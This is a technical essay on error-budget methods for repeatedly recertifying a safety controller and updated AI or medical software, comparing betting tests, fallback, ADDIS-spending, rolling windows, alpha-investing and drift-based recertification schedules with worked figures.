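With ε = 0.02 and an error level of 0.05, the wealth reaches 20 after 451 samples, while a fixed-size test needs 149. Most of this difference comes from the factor t + 1, which results from preparing for every possible rate, and very little comes from looking early. If the auditors fix ε in advance and place half of the initial wealth on a rate of zero, they need only 172 samples. Usama and Qadir prove that no sequential test could do much better than 149.

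The same formulas give the controller's figures. The gap is smaller there because the factor t + 1 matters less when the error level is already very strict.

| Samples needed if none shows a failure | ε = 2%, error level 5% | ε = 5%, error level 0.0083% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size test | 149 | 184 |
| Betting test for one limit fixed in advance | 172 | 196 |
| Betting test that bounds the rate at every limit | 451 | 294 |

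Systems that sometimes fail need far more samples to certify. For an update with a true failure rate of 1%, half the limit, the single-limit betting test took a median of 1,070 samples in simulation and the broader test took 2,340. Checking repeatedly without any correction needs fewer samples but is invalid. When Usama and Qadir recomputed an ordinary 95% confidence limit after every five samples, they wrongly certified 33% of updates whose failure rate was exactly 2%. The single-limit test wrongly certified 3.3% and the broader one 0.05%.

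One share of the budget can cover all the looks within a single recertification, but it can't replace recertification. The controller or its environment may drift, and a betting test only shows that the violation probability was below 5% at some time while the test ran. If neither ever changed, the operators could use the whole 1% for a single broad betting test, which would certify a flawless controller after 193 cases, and keep checking the result for ten years. Separate monthly tests would take 22,080 cases over that time.

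A test with a maximum sample size can be made anytime-valid without losing power. In *Anytime Validity is Free*, Koning and van Meer (2025) start from any valid fixed-size test and track the probability that it will end in a rejection, given the data so far and assuming the hypothesis is true. This running probability is anytime-valid, and after the last observation it equals the result of the original test. In their example with 100 observations, the fixed-size test detects an effect 91% of the time. The standard sequential test detects it 79% of the time if it is tuned to the true effect, and 47% if the effect has to be learned from the data.

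The method rarely gives a definite positive answer early, because later data could still change the outcome. In a test of 521 cases that allows nine failures, the operators can refuse a certificate at the tenth failure but can't issue one until almost all the cases have been checked.

Testers can change plans partway through a test. Suppose they have seen 100 cases without a failure in a 184-case test that allows none. A controller whose violation probability is just over the limit would pass the remaining 84 cases with probability 1.3%, so the testers can replace those cases with any new test on fresh cases that has an error level of up to 1.3%. For example, the earlier test with 371 cases and nine allowed failures has an error level of 0.99%. Switching to it would raise the chance of certifying a controller with a violation probability of 2% from 18% to 79%.

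### Passing on the share of a successful test

A simple recycling rule hands the whole error level of a test to the next one if the test ended in a certificate. Tian and Ramdas call this *online fallback*. If s_k is the fresh share that the spending schedule gives to test k, the level of that test is

a_k = s_k + a_(k−1) if test k − 1 ended in a certificate, and a_k = s_k otherwise.

The graphical procedures of Feng and colleagues pass on shares in a similar way, and fallback is safe for the same reason. Consider a deployment up to its first wrong certificate, at test m. Only tests of unacceptable controllers put the budget at risk, and before test m all of these ended in a refusal and passed nothing on. Their levels, together with that of test m, add up to at most

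Σ (k < m) (a_k − amount passed on by test k) + a_m = s_1 + s_2 + … + s_m ≤ B.

Terms in the sum cancel because the amount each test passes on is also part of the next test's level. The chance of any wrong certificate is then at most B, by the conditional union bound. Fallback never adds to the total budget, unlike alpha-investing, which creates new budget after each success and controls a weaker kind of error.

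If the controller passes every month, the equal split gives the 12th test a level of 0.1%, the 60th a level of 0.5% and the last one the full 1%. These tests need 135, 104 and 90 clean cases instead of 184 each. Over ten years, the total number of cases falls from 22,080 to about 13,100. After a refusal, the level resets to 0.0083% for the next test.

Tian and Ramdas found much smaller gains in simulated scientific testing. When real effects were scattered at random among the hypotheses, fallback made hardly more discoveries than an ordinary spending schedule, because true null hypotheses used up most of the recycled levels. The gain was noticeable only when the real effects were clustered at the start. Fischer, Bofill Roig and Brannath (2024) note in *An Exhaustive ADDIS Principle for Online FWER Control* that the chance of recycling a level falls as the levels shrink. The controller's operators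 are in a better position because most of the designs they submit should be acceptable, and they can enlarge a sample to keep the chance of success high.

The *Šidák correction* replaces the union bound with the exact formula for independent tests. For 120 tests, it raises each level from 0.00833% to 0.00838%, but a held-out test still needs 184 cases. Tian and Ramdas found that its online version gained very little.

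Fallback works only if the operators fix the design before they draw the test sample. A scenario program instead uses its sample to choose the design, and it issues a certificate every month. For a fully supported problem, each certificate is wrong with the full probability β. If the operators passed each month's level on to the next, the levels would add up to about 60%, and the chance of at least one wrong certificate would be about 45%.

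### Charging only for doubtful results

*ADDIS-spending*, also by Tian and Ramdas, recycles more of the budget. It uses each test's p-value, which is the smallest error level at which the data would have supported a certificate. The operators choose two thresholds λ < τ, with suggested values of 1/4 and 1/2. A test with level a_k then costs

- a_k/(τ − λ) if its p-value lies between λ and τ,
- nothing if the p-value is smaller than λ or larger than τ.

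An acceptable controller usually produces a small p-value and a very bad one usually produces a large p-value, so neither uses much of the budget. A controller exactly at the limit ideally has a uniformly distributed p-value, which falls between 1/4 and 1/2 a quarter of the time. The charge is then four times the level, so the average charge is the full level. This distinguishes the method from the similar but invalid practice of fixing the charge after seeing the result.

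Suppose the controller's operators use a simpler version with λ = 1/2 and τ = 1, which counts twice a test's level against the error budget only if the p-value exceeds 1/2. With the telescoping schedule, the first test gets a level of 0.25% and needs 117 clean cases. Later tests keep this level until a p-value exceeds 1/2. For example, two failures in 117 cases are too many for a certificate, but the p-value is only 6.4%, so the next test still gets a level of 0.25%.

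In simulations with 1,000 hypotheses, ADDIS-spending made many more discoveries than ordinary spending, while fallback and Šidák performed about the same as ordinary spending. The advantage of ADDIS-spending grew with the share of real effects and with the number of hypotheses that were far from the boundary. Tian and Ramdas also applied ADDIS-spending to data from an international project that switches off mouse genes one at a time, and it again found more effects at the same error level.

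These gains require stronger assumptions. The p-values of true null hypotheses must be independent of one another and of the other p-values. If only nearby tests depend on each other, the operators can still use the method by applying the full charge to the most recent results. Discarding large p-values also requires that, among those that remain, very small values be no more common than under a uniform distribution.

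Jankovic, Fischer and Brannath (2025), in *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics*, show what goes wrong when p-values are dependent. If two p-values are positively correlated, a small first value makes a small second value more likely. The small first value also uses none of the error budget, so the second test keeps a high significance level exactly when an error has become more likely. Their method allows any dependence, but in general it guarantees the error rate only in the limit of large samples, which is little help to operators who rely on an error level of 0.0083%.

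Jankovic and colleagues note that the simpler version without discarding only requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier ones. A fresh sample every month meets this condition, but overlapping data windows generally don't. Fischer and colleagues improved ADDIS by multiplying each deduction from the budget by one minus the remaining budget. With a budget of 1%, this makes each deduction at most 1% smaller. They also proved that no valid method can enlarge the set of outcomes in which the improved version makes at least one discovery.

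### Dejavu: recycling both data and budget

Tangri and Calliess combine betting tests with fallback in Dejavu, a method from November 2026 for control policies that learn in a simulator. Its limit is on a policy's expected total cost per run, with later costs discounted, rather than on the probability of a violation. A candidate policy may replace the current one only after a test that uses no data from the candidate.

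Instead, the operators record runs of the current policy and reweight them. Suppose that in some situation the current policy brakes half the time and the candidate would brake 60% of the time. A run in which the system braked then counts 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times, and a run in which it didn't counts 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times. Multiplying these ratios across all the decisions in a run gives the run's weight, and the average weighted cost then equals the candidate's expected cost. The operators apply a betting test to the weighted costs and promote the candidate as soon as the evidence shows that its expected cost is within the limit.

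After a refusal, the operators keep the recorded runs and test the next candidate on them, collecting more only if necessary. After a promotion, they start a new set of runs, because a different policy is now in service. All tests of candidates against the same current policy form a *stream*. No candidate in a stream may depend on the recorded runs or on earlier test results from that stream. The operators also fix the levels of all tests in a stream before they record its first run.

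The budget reaches the streams by the telescoping schedule. Part of each stream's new share goes to its first test, and the rest is a *reserve* for tests after a refusal, which the telescoping schedule divides again. The reserve fraction is

(refusals so far + 1)/(tests so far + 2),

so it follows the observed refusal rate. The first test of a stream also receives the level of the test that promoted the current policy. If every candidate passes, the first three tests get 1/4, 13/36 and 61/144 of the whole budget, and the level rises towards about 65% of it. Without recycling, the tenth stream would have less than 1% of the budget.

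The theorem bounds the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy by α_0 + α, where α_0 covers the chance that the initial policy is unsafe and α is the budget for all later tests. The proof follows the one for fallback, with streams in place of single tests. Within a stream, the proof has to count every test that could have been run, because the shared data determine how many are run.

The amount of data depends mainly on the *slack* s, which is the distance between the candidate's expected weighted cost and the limit, after an allowance for costs beyond the recorded horizon. Let σ² be the variance of the weighted cost and Γ the distance from the limit to the largest possible weighted cost, with the same allowance. The expected number of runs before promotion is at least

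2 ln(1/α_k) · max((1 + σ²/s²)/κ, Γ/s),

where κ depends on the range of the costs and is close to 1 when the limit is a small part of that range. With the best fixed stake, the expected number is at most

4 (ln(1/α_k) + ln κ) · max(1 + σ²/s², Γ/s).

A poor simulator tends to propose candidates with less slack, which raises the cost of testing but leaves the guarantee intact.

The experiments covered three benchmarks with 20 random seeds each. In one, a simulated running robot must not exceed a speed limit. In another, a robot has to reach a goal without entering hazard areas, and in the third an agent crosses a small frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles. All three simulators were deliberately too optimistic. Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with three other methods:

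| Method | How it changes the policy | Cost limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Trains directly in production | Often exceeded | Highest |
| Dejavu | Trains in simulation and tests before deployment | Kept | Highest among the safe methods |
| SPiDR | Trains in simulation with a safety penalty, without a test | Kept | Lower than Dejavu |
| HCPI | Trains on production data and tests before deployment | Kept | Barely improved |

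SPiDR used no production data for training, but its penalty had to be tuned for each production environment. HCPI differs from Dejavu in its candidates, its statistical bound and its use of data, so the comparison doesn't show how much recycling contributed. Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm the 10% total error probability that the experiments allowed, because even if all 20 runs were safe, they would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 14%.

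Dejavu still needs a lot of data. In the running task, the cost limit was 5, but the largest possible weighted cost was about 272. The lower bound implies that a candidate with an expected cost of 3 would need over 1,060 runs on average to pass the first test, but the experiments allowed only 1,024 per test. To save data, a test stops early when promotion has become unlikely. Stopping early can lose a good candidate, but it uses none of the safety budget because it can't cause a bad one to be promoted.

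The betting test needs bounded weights, so Dejavu cuts off each cumulative weight at about 2.7. The theorem assumes that no weight exceeds this value, which was not exactly true in these experiments. After the cut-off, the weights kept an average of 80%, 92% and 98% of their total in the three benchmarks. The cut-off leads Dejavu to underestimate a candidate's cost. If the weights in the running task had kept 80% of their total at every step, the bound on this bias would be about 20, four times the cost limit. The measured costs of the deployed policies are therefore better evidence of safety in that task than the theorem.

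Dejavu also assumes that the production environment never changes. If it drifts, recorded runs describe conditions that no longer exist, and a policy that was safe at promotion can become unsafe without any new test. The controller's operators could still use fallback, since it only requires each certificate to be correct for the conditions of its own sample. They would have to limit data reuse to a few months and subtract the drift since collection from their allowance of five percentage points.

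### Slack from correlated errors

Correlation between errors can also make the lifetime guarantee stricter than necessary. *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution* (Das and Bhandari, 2019) studies many tests whose results follow normal distributions with the same correlation ρ between every pair. When the tests share an error budget α equally, the chance of any error is at most α(1 − ρ) in the limit of many tests. With ρ = 0.5, a budget of 1% would give an error probability of at most 0.5%. *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal* (2021) proves that this probability tends to zero for any positive ρ as the number of tests grows, and *Asymptotics in Multiple Hypotheses Testing under Dependence* (2024) extends the result to a wide class of other distributions.

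Each result is the sum of a part common to all tests and a part specific to that test. Splitting the allowed error probability equally among K tests raises the threshold for an error roughly in proportion to √(2 ln K). The largest of the individual parts grows only like √(1 − ρ) · √(2 ln K), and the common part doesn't grow with K. The chance that at least one result reaches the threshold therefore falls as K increases.

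To use this slack, the operators would have to know how correlated the errors are. They can't learn this from the errors themselves, which are very rare and usually go unnoticed. Correlation between ordinary monthly results is easier to measure, but it is a poor guide to how often rare errors coincide. If the operators assumed too much correlation, the true error probability could exceed 1%. If they draw fresh samples for designs fixed in advance, the errors are independent, and the equal split leaves almost no slack.

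Operators know the correlation when it follows from how they use the data, as with repeated looks at one sample or several tests on one data set. The methods of Lan and DeMets and of Feng and colleagues rely on this. For separate monthly tests, even a known correlation would help little. If the operators could prove that the true error probability was half the union bound, they could double each level, which would reduce a held-out test from 184 cases to 170.

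## Rolling windows and error fractions for deployments without an end

Betting tests and recycled shares reduce the number of samples needed, but a strict lifetime budget still requires larger tests as the shares shrink. Some operators can't enlarge their tests. The controller meets only 100 new cases a month in service, and collecting more may be too expensive or too slow. If the sample size is capped, the shares eventually become so small that even a perfect test result can't support a certificate. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, call this kind of breakdown *alpha-death*, after the letter statisticians use for an error budget. Operators who want to continue indefinitely have to accept a weaker guarantee.

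### When a capped test can no longer certify

Even with no failures, a held-out test with n cases supports an error level no smaller than (1 − ε)^n, so the k-th attempt can lead to a certificate only if

β_k ≥ (1 − ε)^n.

Every attempt that could succeed uses at least (1 − ε)^n of the lifetime budget B, so there can be at most B/(1 − ε)^n of them, whatever the spending schedule. For the controller, with B = 1% and ε = 5%, the limits are:

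| Cases per test | Attempts that can succeed: halving | Telescoping | Best possible schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 184 | 6 | 10 | 125 |
| 371 | 20 | 1,355 | 1.8 million |

With only the 100 cases from a month of service, the 1% budget covers a single certificate. Every 14 additional cases roughly double the limit in the last column. The fallback rule passes on the budget share of any test that ends in a certificate. Such a test therefore uses none of the budget, and B/(1 − ε)^n limits the number of refusals instead of the number of attempts.

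A controller can become very unlikely to pass certification long before passing becomes impossible. Suppose the controller's true violation probability is 2%, each test has 371 cases, and the operators use the telescoping schedule. In the first month, the test allows eight failures and the controller has a 67% chance of passing. By month 12, the test allows four failures and the chance of passing is 14%. In month 120, it allows one failure and the chance is 0.5%.

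Alpha-death doesn't occur if testers can produce as much data as they need. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes AI systems that analyse data and keep receiving updates. A validator tests each update on newly simulated data that contains no real effect. The chance of ever deploying a version whose false positive rate is too high stays below a fixed limit, however many updates there are. The controller's operators have no simulator they trust enough for this, so they must choose between larger samples and a weaker guarantee.

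### A budget for a rolling window

One way to weaken the guarantee is to limit errors over a recent period instead of the whole deployment. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) developed such a rule in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The US Food and Drug Administration's proposal for updating medical software required manufacturers to follow an agreed procedure but did not specify how that procedure should control errors.

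Their rule limits the *bad approval count*, the expected number of bad approvals in the last W time steps. The manufacturer subtracts each test's level from the budget when the test starts and adds it back when the test leaves the window, so the levels of the tests in a window never add up to more than the budget. The conditional union bound, applied to one window at a time, then shows that the bad approval count is at most the budget. The probability of at least one bad approval in the window is also at most the budget, because it can't exceed the expected number.

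For the controller, a budget of 1% for each window of W months allows a level of 1%/W for every monthly test, indefinitely:

| Window | Level of each test | Clean cases per test | Limit on any wrong certificate in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 0.2% | 122 | 24% |
| 12 months | 0.083% | 139 | 10% |
| 120 months | 0.0083% | 184 | 1% |

Drift uses up the controller's allowance after five months, so the five-month window covers all the certificates that have not yet expired. On any date chosen in advance, those certificates are all correct with probability 99%. If the operators have only 100 cases a month, each test needs a level of 0.59%, and they can promise that the chance of issuing any wrong certificate in a given five months is at most 3%.

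The guarantee does not cover a window that someone picks after seeing the results. Over ten years, the chance that some window contains a wrong certificate equals the chance that at least one certificate is wrong, which can be as high as the value in the last column of the table.

Ramdas and colleagues mention restarting the procedure every quarter or calendar year as a simpler alternative, but operators could then allow a 1% chance of error in December and another 1% in January. A rolling window prevents this because December's 1% still counts in January.

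### Gradual deterioration through successive approvals

An update can pass a valid test and still make a system slightly worse. Regulators often accept a new medical product if it is worse than an existing one by no more than a small margin. If each product is compared only with the one before it, these small losses can add up. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*.

Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated this for software that detects a disease. They measured its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lowered neither by more than 5 percentage points. In one scenario, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every update was acceptable compared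 with the previous version, but every two consecutive updates lowered each measure by 1.25 points.

The rolling-window rule had a budget of 0.2 expected bad approvals in a window of 15 time steps. It also required an update to be acceptable in comparison with every version approved so far. The other policies tested at a fixed level of 5%. The averages over 50 runs of 200 time steps were:

| Policy | Versions approved, including the first | Final sensitivity | Final specificity | Most bad approvals in a window |
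|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 1.0 | 0.788 | 0.787 | 0 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 9.9 | 0.715 | 0.719 | 1.18 |
| Compare with the first version | 2.2 | 0.779 | 0.778 | 0.06 |
| Rolling window, compare with all approved versions | 2.0 | 0.778 | 0.781 | 0 |

Comparing updates only with the first version worked well here but failed when the proposals improved at first and then repeatedly got worse and recovered. Any version better than the first could replace a much better one, and up to 6.3 of the approvals in a window were bad. The rolling-window rule again made no bad approvals, and both measures ended at 0.80, compared with 0.75.

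The stricter rolling-window rule delays improvements. When every proposal was four points better than the current version on both measures, sensitivity averaged 0.753 over the run under the rolling window and 0.771 when each update only had to match the last approved version.

A drifting system had a more serious problem when the versions changed places over time, so that an update that looked better on past data was worse later. Under the rolling-window rule, both measures ended at about 63%, while the first version would have reached 77% if it had never been updated. The rule assumes that the comparison between versions stays roughly constant, and the paper that proposes it recommends checking this before using the rule. The paper also concludes that an automatic policy cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss of performance, and suggests a full review by human experts every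 couple of years.

The controller is less vulnerable to gradual deterioration because each certificate compares the design with a fixed limit of 5%. If the operators instead approved any redesign at most one percentage point worse than the current one, five approvals could take a controller from 2% to 7%. A fixed limit prevents this but still allows a rise from 2% to just under 5%.

### Earning back the budget

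A different approach limits the fraction of certificates that are wrong. Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, introduced a procedure that earns new budget with each success. In terms of certificates, the operators choose a target fraction α and start with a *wealth* of α(1 − α). For each test, they choose a level β_k and then update the wealth:

- If the test ends in a refusal, they lose β_k/(1 − β_k).
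- If it ends in a certificate, they gain α.

The amount risked may never exceed the current wealth. With a target of 1%, the initial wealth is 0.99%, and one certificate raises it to 1.99%.

The procedure controls the *marginal false discovery rate*. For certificates, this means that

expected number of wrong certificates ≤ α · (expected number of certificates + 1 − α).

The proof follows the quantity

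A = α · (certificates so far) − (wrong certificates so far) + α(1 − α) − (current wealth),

which starts at zero. Cook, Dubey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Aware Generalized α-Investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, explain that A never falls on average:

1. If an acceptable controller gets a certificate, the first term and the wealth both rise by α, so A stays the same. If it is refused, the wealth falls and A rises.
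2. If an unacceptable controller gets a certificate, A falls by 1. This happens with probability at most β_k.
3. If an unacceptable controller is refused, A rises by β_k/(1 − β_k). When the chance of a certificate is exactly β_k, the expected gain is (1 − β_k) · β_k/(1 − β_k) = β_k, which cancels the expected loss in step 2.

The expected value of A is therefore at least zero. Since the wealth is never negative, rearranging gives the limit on wrong certificates. Like the conditional union bound, the argument requires each test to have its stated level given everything that happened before.

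This guarantee is much weaker than the lifetime budget. With α = 1% and 100 expected certificates, it allows an average of about one wrong certificate per deployment, whereas the lifetime budget allows wrong certificates in at most one deployment in a hundred. The two guarantees are similar only when every submitted controller is unacceptable, because every certificate is then wrong and the inequality limits the expected number of wrong certificates to α.

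The marginal rate divides the expected number of wrong certificates by the expected number issued, whereas the ordinary *false discovery rate* averages the fraction of wrong certificates across deployments. Suppose half of all deployments issue one certificate, which is wrong, and the other half issue 99 correct ones. The marginal rate is then 0.5/50, or 1%, but the ordinary rate is 50%. Robertson and colleagues recommend the ordinary rate as the default and the marginal rate where no method can guarantee the ordinary one. They also describe a limit on the chance that the fraction ever exceeds a threshold. This suits short sequences of tests, where the actual fraction can be far from its average.

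### How the wealth grows and runs out

Earning back the budget avoids alpha-death only if tests succeed often enough. If each test's level equals the target of 1%, a certificate adds about as much wealth as a refusal removes, so wealth grows when slightly more than half of the tests succeed. Cook and colleagues prove more general conditions, which depend on the tests' power and on how often the tested hypothesis is true.

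Suppose that 90% of the designs the operators submit have a true violation probability of 2% and the rest have one just over the 5% limit. A test that allows no failures in 90 cases issues a certificate only 15% of the time, so the wealth shrinks. A test that allows nine failures in 371 cases has about the same level but issues a certificate 71% of the time, so the wealth grows. Operators whose samples are too small to recognise good designs will run out of budget under alpha-investing too.

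A long run of successes causes the opposite problem by making later tests too easy to pass. Suppose the controller passes every month and the operators always risk half of their wealth. The first test has a level of 0.49% and needs 104 clean cases. The 11th has a level of 5.2% and needs 58. The 120th has a level of 37% and needs only 20, so a controller just over the limit would pass it 36% of the time. Ramdas and colleagues call this *piggybacking*, because later tests rely on the success of earlier ones. Wrong certificates can become frequent for a time even while their fraction over the whole deployment stays low.

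Cook and colleagues give an example in which 99% of the first 100 hypotheses concerned real effects, but only 5% of the next 100 did. A standard investing rule made eight false discoveries after the change, and their own method made none in that run. Their method accounts for how likely each hypothesis is to be true. It sets the amount a test deducts from the wealth and the amount a discovery adds so that the wealth stays the same on average.

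Operators can also produce such a run deliberately by recertifying an excellent, unchanged controller many times. They could then spend the accumulated wealth on a doubtful redesign. Cook and colleagues note that Foster and Stine had already discussed ethical concerns about ordering tests this way.

### Giving less weight to old certificates

To reduce piggybacking, Ramdas and colleagues use a *decaying-memory* false discovery rate, in which a certificate issued m tests ago has weight δ^m in both the number of wrong certificates and the total. With monthly tests and δ = 0.9, a certificate from a year ago counts for 28% of a new one. The wealth earned from old certificates also decays, so certificates issued in one year add little to the error budget several years later.

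The wealth can still run out after a series of refusals. Ramdas and colleagues suggest that testers then pause testing until the weighted number of past discoveries is close to zero, and start again. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) object in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* that testers may miss important discoveries during the pause, and that no theorem shows the error rate stays controlled after the restart.

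They propose a minimum level for every test instead. They add a constant η to the weighted number of discoveries in the denominator, which leaves some budget even when there have been no recent discoveries. The minimum level is

α · η · (1 − δ).

If every test used this level, the weighted sum of the levels would be at most αη, because 1 + δ + δ² + … equals 1/(1 − δ). For the controller, α = 1%, η = 1 and δ = 0.9 give a minimum level of 0.1%, or 135 clean cases per test. This is much like a ten-month rolling window, except that a test's weight fades instead of dropping to zero at the end.

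Rebjock and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 20,000 observations, with δ = 0.99 and a target of 10%. As anomalies became rarer, the standard methods stopped finding them, while those with a minimum level still found a substantial share. However, the methods with a minimum level had a larger fraction of false alarms over the whole stream, though the weighted fraction stayed under control. In certification, a "discovery" is an acceptable controller, and these should be common, so a minimum level matters mainly after a long run of refusals, such as when a faulty component makes the controller fail its tests for a year.

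The basic guarantee requires independent test results. If each result depends only on the last few results, the method can still control a marginal version of the rate by delaying the budget earned from each discovery. *e-GAI* (2025) adapts decaying memory to e-values, the measures of evidence that betting tests produce.

### A simulation of repeated re-entry

deVadoss compared three ways of setting error levels for AI systems that leave service and need a new audit before they return. The study is synthetic: it simulates audit results from assumed failure rates and involves no real AI system. Each of 5,000 simulated histories had 24 re-entries. An audit had 400 cases and tested whether the failure rate was below 5%, with an error budget of 5%. In 70% of the episodes the system was good, with a failure rate of 2%. In the others it was exactly at the 5% limit and should not have been certified.

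| Rule | Histories with any false certification | Good episodes certified | Marginal false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the level each time | 1% | 21% | 0.3% |
| Fixed level | 23% | 94% | 1.6% |
| Alpha-investing | 34% | 92% | 2.7% |

With halving, hardly any good systems were certified after the 15th re-entry. Alpha-investing prevented this and kept the marginal rate below 5%, but a third of the histories contained a false certification.

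The fixed level did better than alpha-investing on all three measures, partly because a large share of the systems were good. If all 24 systems had been at the limit, the fixed level would have had a 58% chance of certifying at least one of them, compared with at most a 5% chance for alpha-investing.

The poor result for halving is only weak evidence against strict control in general. The number of re-entries was known, so the 5% could have been split equally. Each audit could then have allowed eight failures, which would have certified 59% of the good episodes and kept the chance of any false certification within 5%. Larger audits would certify a larger share.

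The differences in error rates also depend on how bad the unacceptable systems are. When deVadoss gave them a failure rate of 8% instead of 5%, none of the rules falsely certified a system in more than 0.1% of the histories. deVadoss added the systems at the 5% limit after a first run because the original plan could not show how errors accumulate. The study therefore concerns systems that only just fail to qualify, for which a wrong certificate does the least harm.

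### Whether correct certificates can make up for wrong ones

deVadoss argues that the fraction of certified deployments that are unacceptable is "arguably the quantity a regulator cares about". A regulator who oversees thousands of systems will make some mistakes under any workable rule. If one certificate in a hundred is wrong, the regulator can plan inspections and recalls for that number. A strict limit on any error across all these systems would require much larger audits and would keep many good systems out of service. A regulator concerned about a few dangerous systems can give their certificates more weight, as Ramdas and colleagues show, although correct certificates for those systems then also count for more.

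The operator of one dangerous system has reason to reject this exchange. Under a limit on the fraction, every correct certificate increases the number of wrong ones allowed, but correct certificates do not make up for the harm a wrong one causes, whether they come before or after it. Clinical trials are in a similar situation. Robertson and colleagues note that trials more often apply the stricter standard of limiting the chance of any false claim, because they test relatively few hypotheses and have to meet regulatory requirements.

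A fraction is also easy to manipulate. With a 1% target, 120 monthly certificates allow about 1.2 wrong ones on average. Recertifying the same controller daily over the same ten years would allow about 36, even though the extra certificates add little information. Feng, Emerson and Simon anticipated this problem with a second rule, which limits the ratio of bad approvals to genuine improvements. A manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two similar versions, so the rule counts as improvements only versions that a test has shown to be better than the previous benchmark. It performed much like the rolling window in most of their simulations and did slightly better when versions improved quickly.

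A rolling window therefore suits the controller better than a fraction, and it can also satisfy a regulator. Suppose 1,000 operators each limit their expected number of wrong certificates to 0.01 in any 12 months. The regulator should expect at most ten wrong certificates a year. If most monthly tests succeed, they produce about 12,000 certificates a year, so fewer than 0.1% should be wrong. A 1% limit on the fraction alone would allow 120 wrong certificates a year, and all of them could belong to a few controllers.

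## Timing recertification when the drift rate is bounded

A deployment-wide guarantee is easier to keep when the deployment needs fewer certificates. The controller's 120 certificates were issued monthly, regardless of how long each one lasts. If the operators know a bound on the drift rate, they can calculate when a certificate expires and replace it then.

### How long a certificate lasts

Since a drift of at most v a month in total variation distance raises the violation probability of an unchanged design by at most v a month, a design certified at ε₀ stays within the tolerated limit ε_max for

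L = (ε_max − ε₀)/v

months. For the controller this gives the familiar five months, so ten years require 24 certificates. With an equal split, each has an error level of 0.042%, and the simple formula asks for 40 × (7.8 + 10), or about 711 cases. Here is how this schedule compares with a monthly and a yearly calendar:

| Schedule, certifying at 5% | Certificates | Cases each | Cases in ten years | Same total by the exact binomial tail | Time with the 10% limit proved |
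|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 120 | 776 | 93,000 | 62,500 | Always |
| Every 5 months | 24 | 711 | 17,000 | 11,400 | Always |
| Yearly | 10 | 676 | 6,800 | 4,500 | 5 months in 12 |

Recertifying once a year takes little work because it leaves the 10% limit unproved for seven months of every twelve. The controller may still be within the limit during those months, but the operators would have no certificate proving it. A design computed from 676 cases has an average violation probability of at most 1.5%, and even the fastest drift would take eight and a half months to raise that from 1.5% to 10%.

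Recertifying every 2.5 months instead of every 5 takes about 18,400 more cases over ten years. Only 1,300 of these are needed to meet the stricter error levels, and the rest are needed because recertification happens twice as often. The earlier comparison of monthly and daily calendars showed the same pattern.

### Splitting the limit between sampling and drift

The operators can choose ε₀. A low value leaves more room for drift, so certificates last longer, but each needs a larger sample. Over T months they need T/L certificates, and the simple formula gives a total of

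2Tv(ln(1/β) + d) / (ε₀(ε_max − ε₀)).

If we ignore the slow change in the logarithm, the total is lowest at ε₀ = ε_max/2, which maximizes ε₀(ε_max − ε₀). Half of the limit then covers sampling and half covers drift. Accounting for the logarithm moves the controller's optimum from 5% to about 4.9%, which barely lowers the total.

| Certified limit ε₀ | Lifetime in months | Certificates | Cases each | Total |
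|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 15 | 1,731 | 26,000 |
| 4% | 6 | 20 | 880 | 17,600 |
| 5% | 5 | 24 | 711 | 17,100 |
| 6% | 4 | 30 | 600 | 18,000 |
| 8% | 2 | 60 | 467 | 28,000 |
| 9% | 1 | 120 | 431 | 51,700 |

Certifying at any level from 4% to 6% takes about the same total number of cases. The last row is useful to operators who must recertify monthly for another reason, such as a regulator's rule. They only need to certify at 9%, which cuts the total from 93,000 cases to 51,700.

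At the best split, the total is

8Tv(ln(1/β) + d)/ε_max².

Doubling the drift rate therefore roughly doubles the data required, but halving the tolerated limit roughly quadruples it, because each certificate needs twice as many cases and lasts half as long. With a limit of 5% instead of 10%, the controller would need about 71,000 cases.

The split is the same for a held-out test, because its sample size is also roughly proportional to 1/ε₀. A test that allows no failures needs 152 cases at each of the 24 dates, or about 3,650 over ten years, compared with 22,080 under the monthly calendar.

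### The age of the sample

These totals assume that the operators collect each sample on the day they issue the certificate. At 200 cases a month, 711 cases take 3.6 months to collect, so conditions may have drifted by 3.6 percentage points since the oldest case arrived. If the operators treat every case as 3.6 months old, the certificate has only 1.4 months left. The next sample takes another 3.6 months, so each certificate expires about two months before its replacement is ready.

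Collecting N cases at a rate of r a month takes N/r months, which must be less than the lifetime L. Substituting the simple formula for N and choosing ε₀ = ε_max/2 gives the lowest possible rate,

r = 8v(ln(1/β) + d)/ε_max²,

which is about 142 cases a month for the controller. With this way of counting age, no schedule works at a slower rate, because every certificate expires before the operators can issue it. Raising ε₀ makes the sample smaller but uses up the drift allowance, and lowering it has the opposite effect.

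Even collecting 142 cases a month is not enough to keep the controller certified all the time. If each certificate uses a separate sample, it has to remain valid while the operators collect the next one. The two collection periods must then fit into five months, which requires 48 certificates of 739 cases each, or about 296 cases a month.

Operators who collect only 200 cases a month can reuse data by solving the same program each month on the latest 776 cases. The oldest case is 3.9 months old when the certificate is computed and 4.9 months old when it is replaced, which is just within the limit. As with other overlapping windows, the error budget remains valid only if the operators follow a fixed plan.

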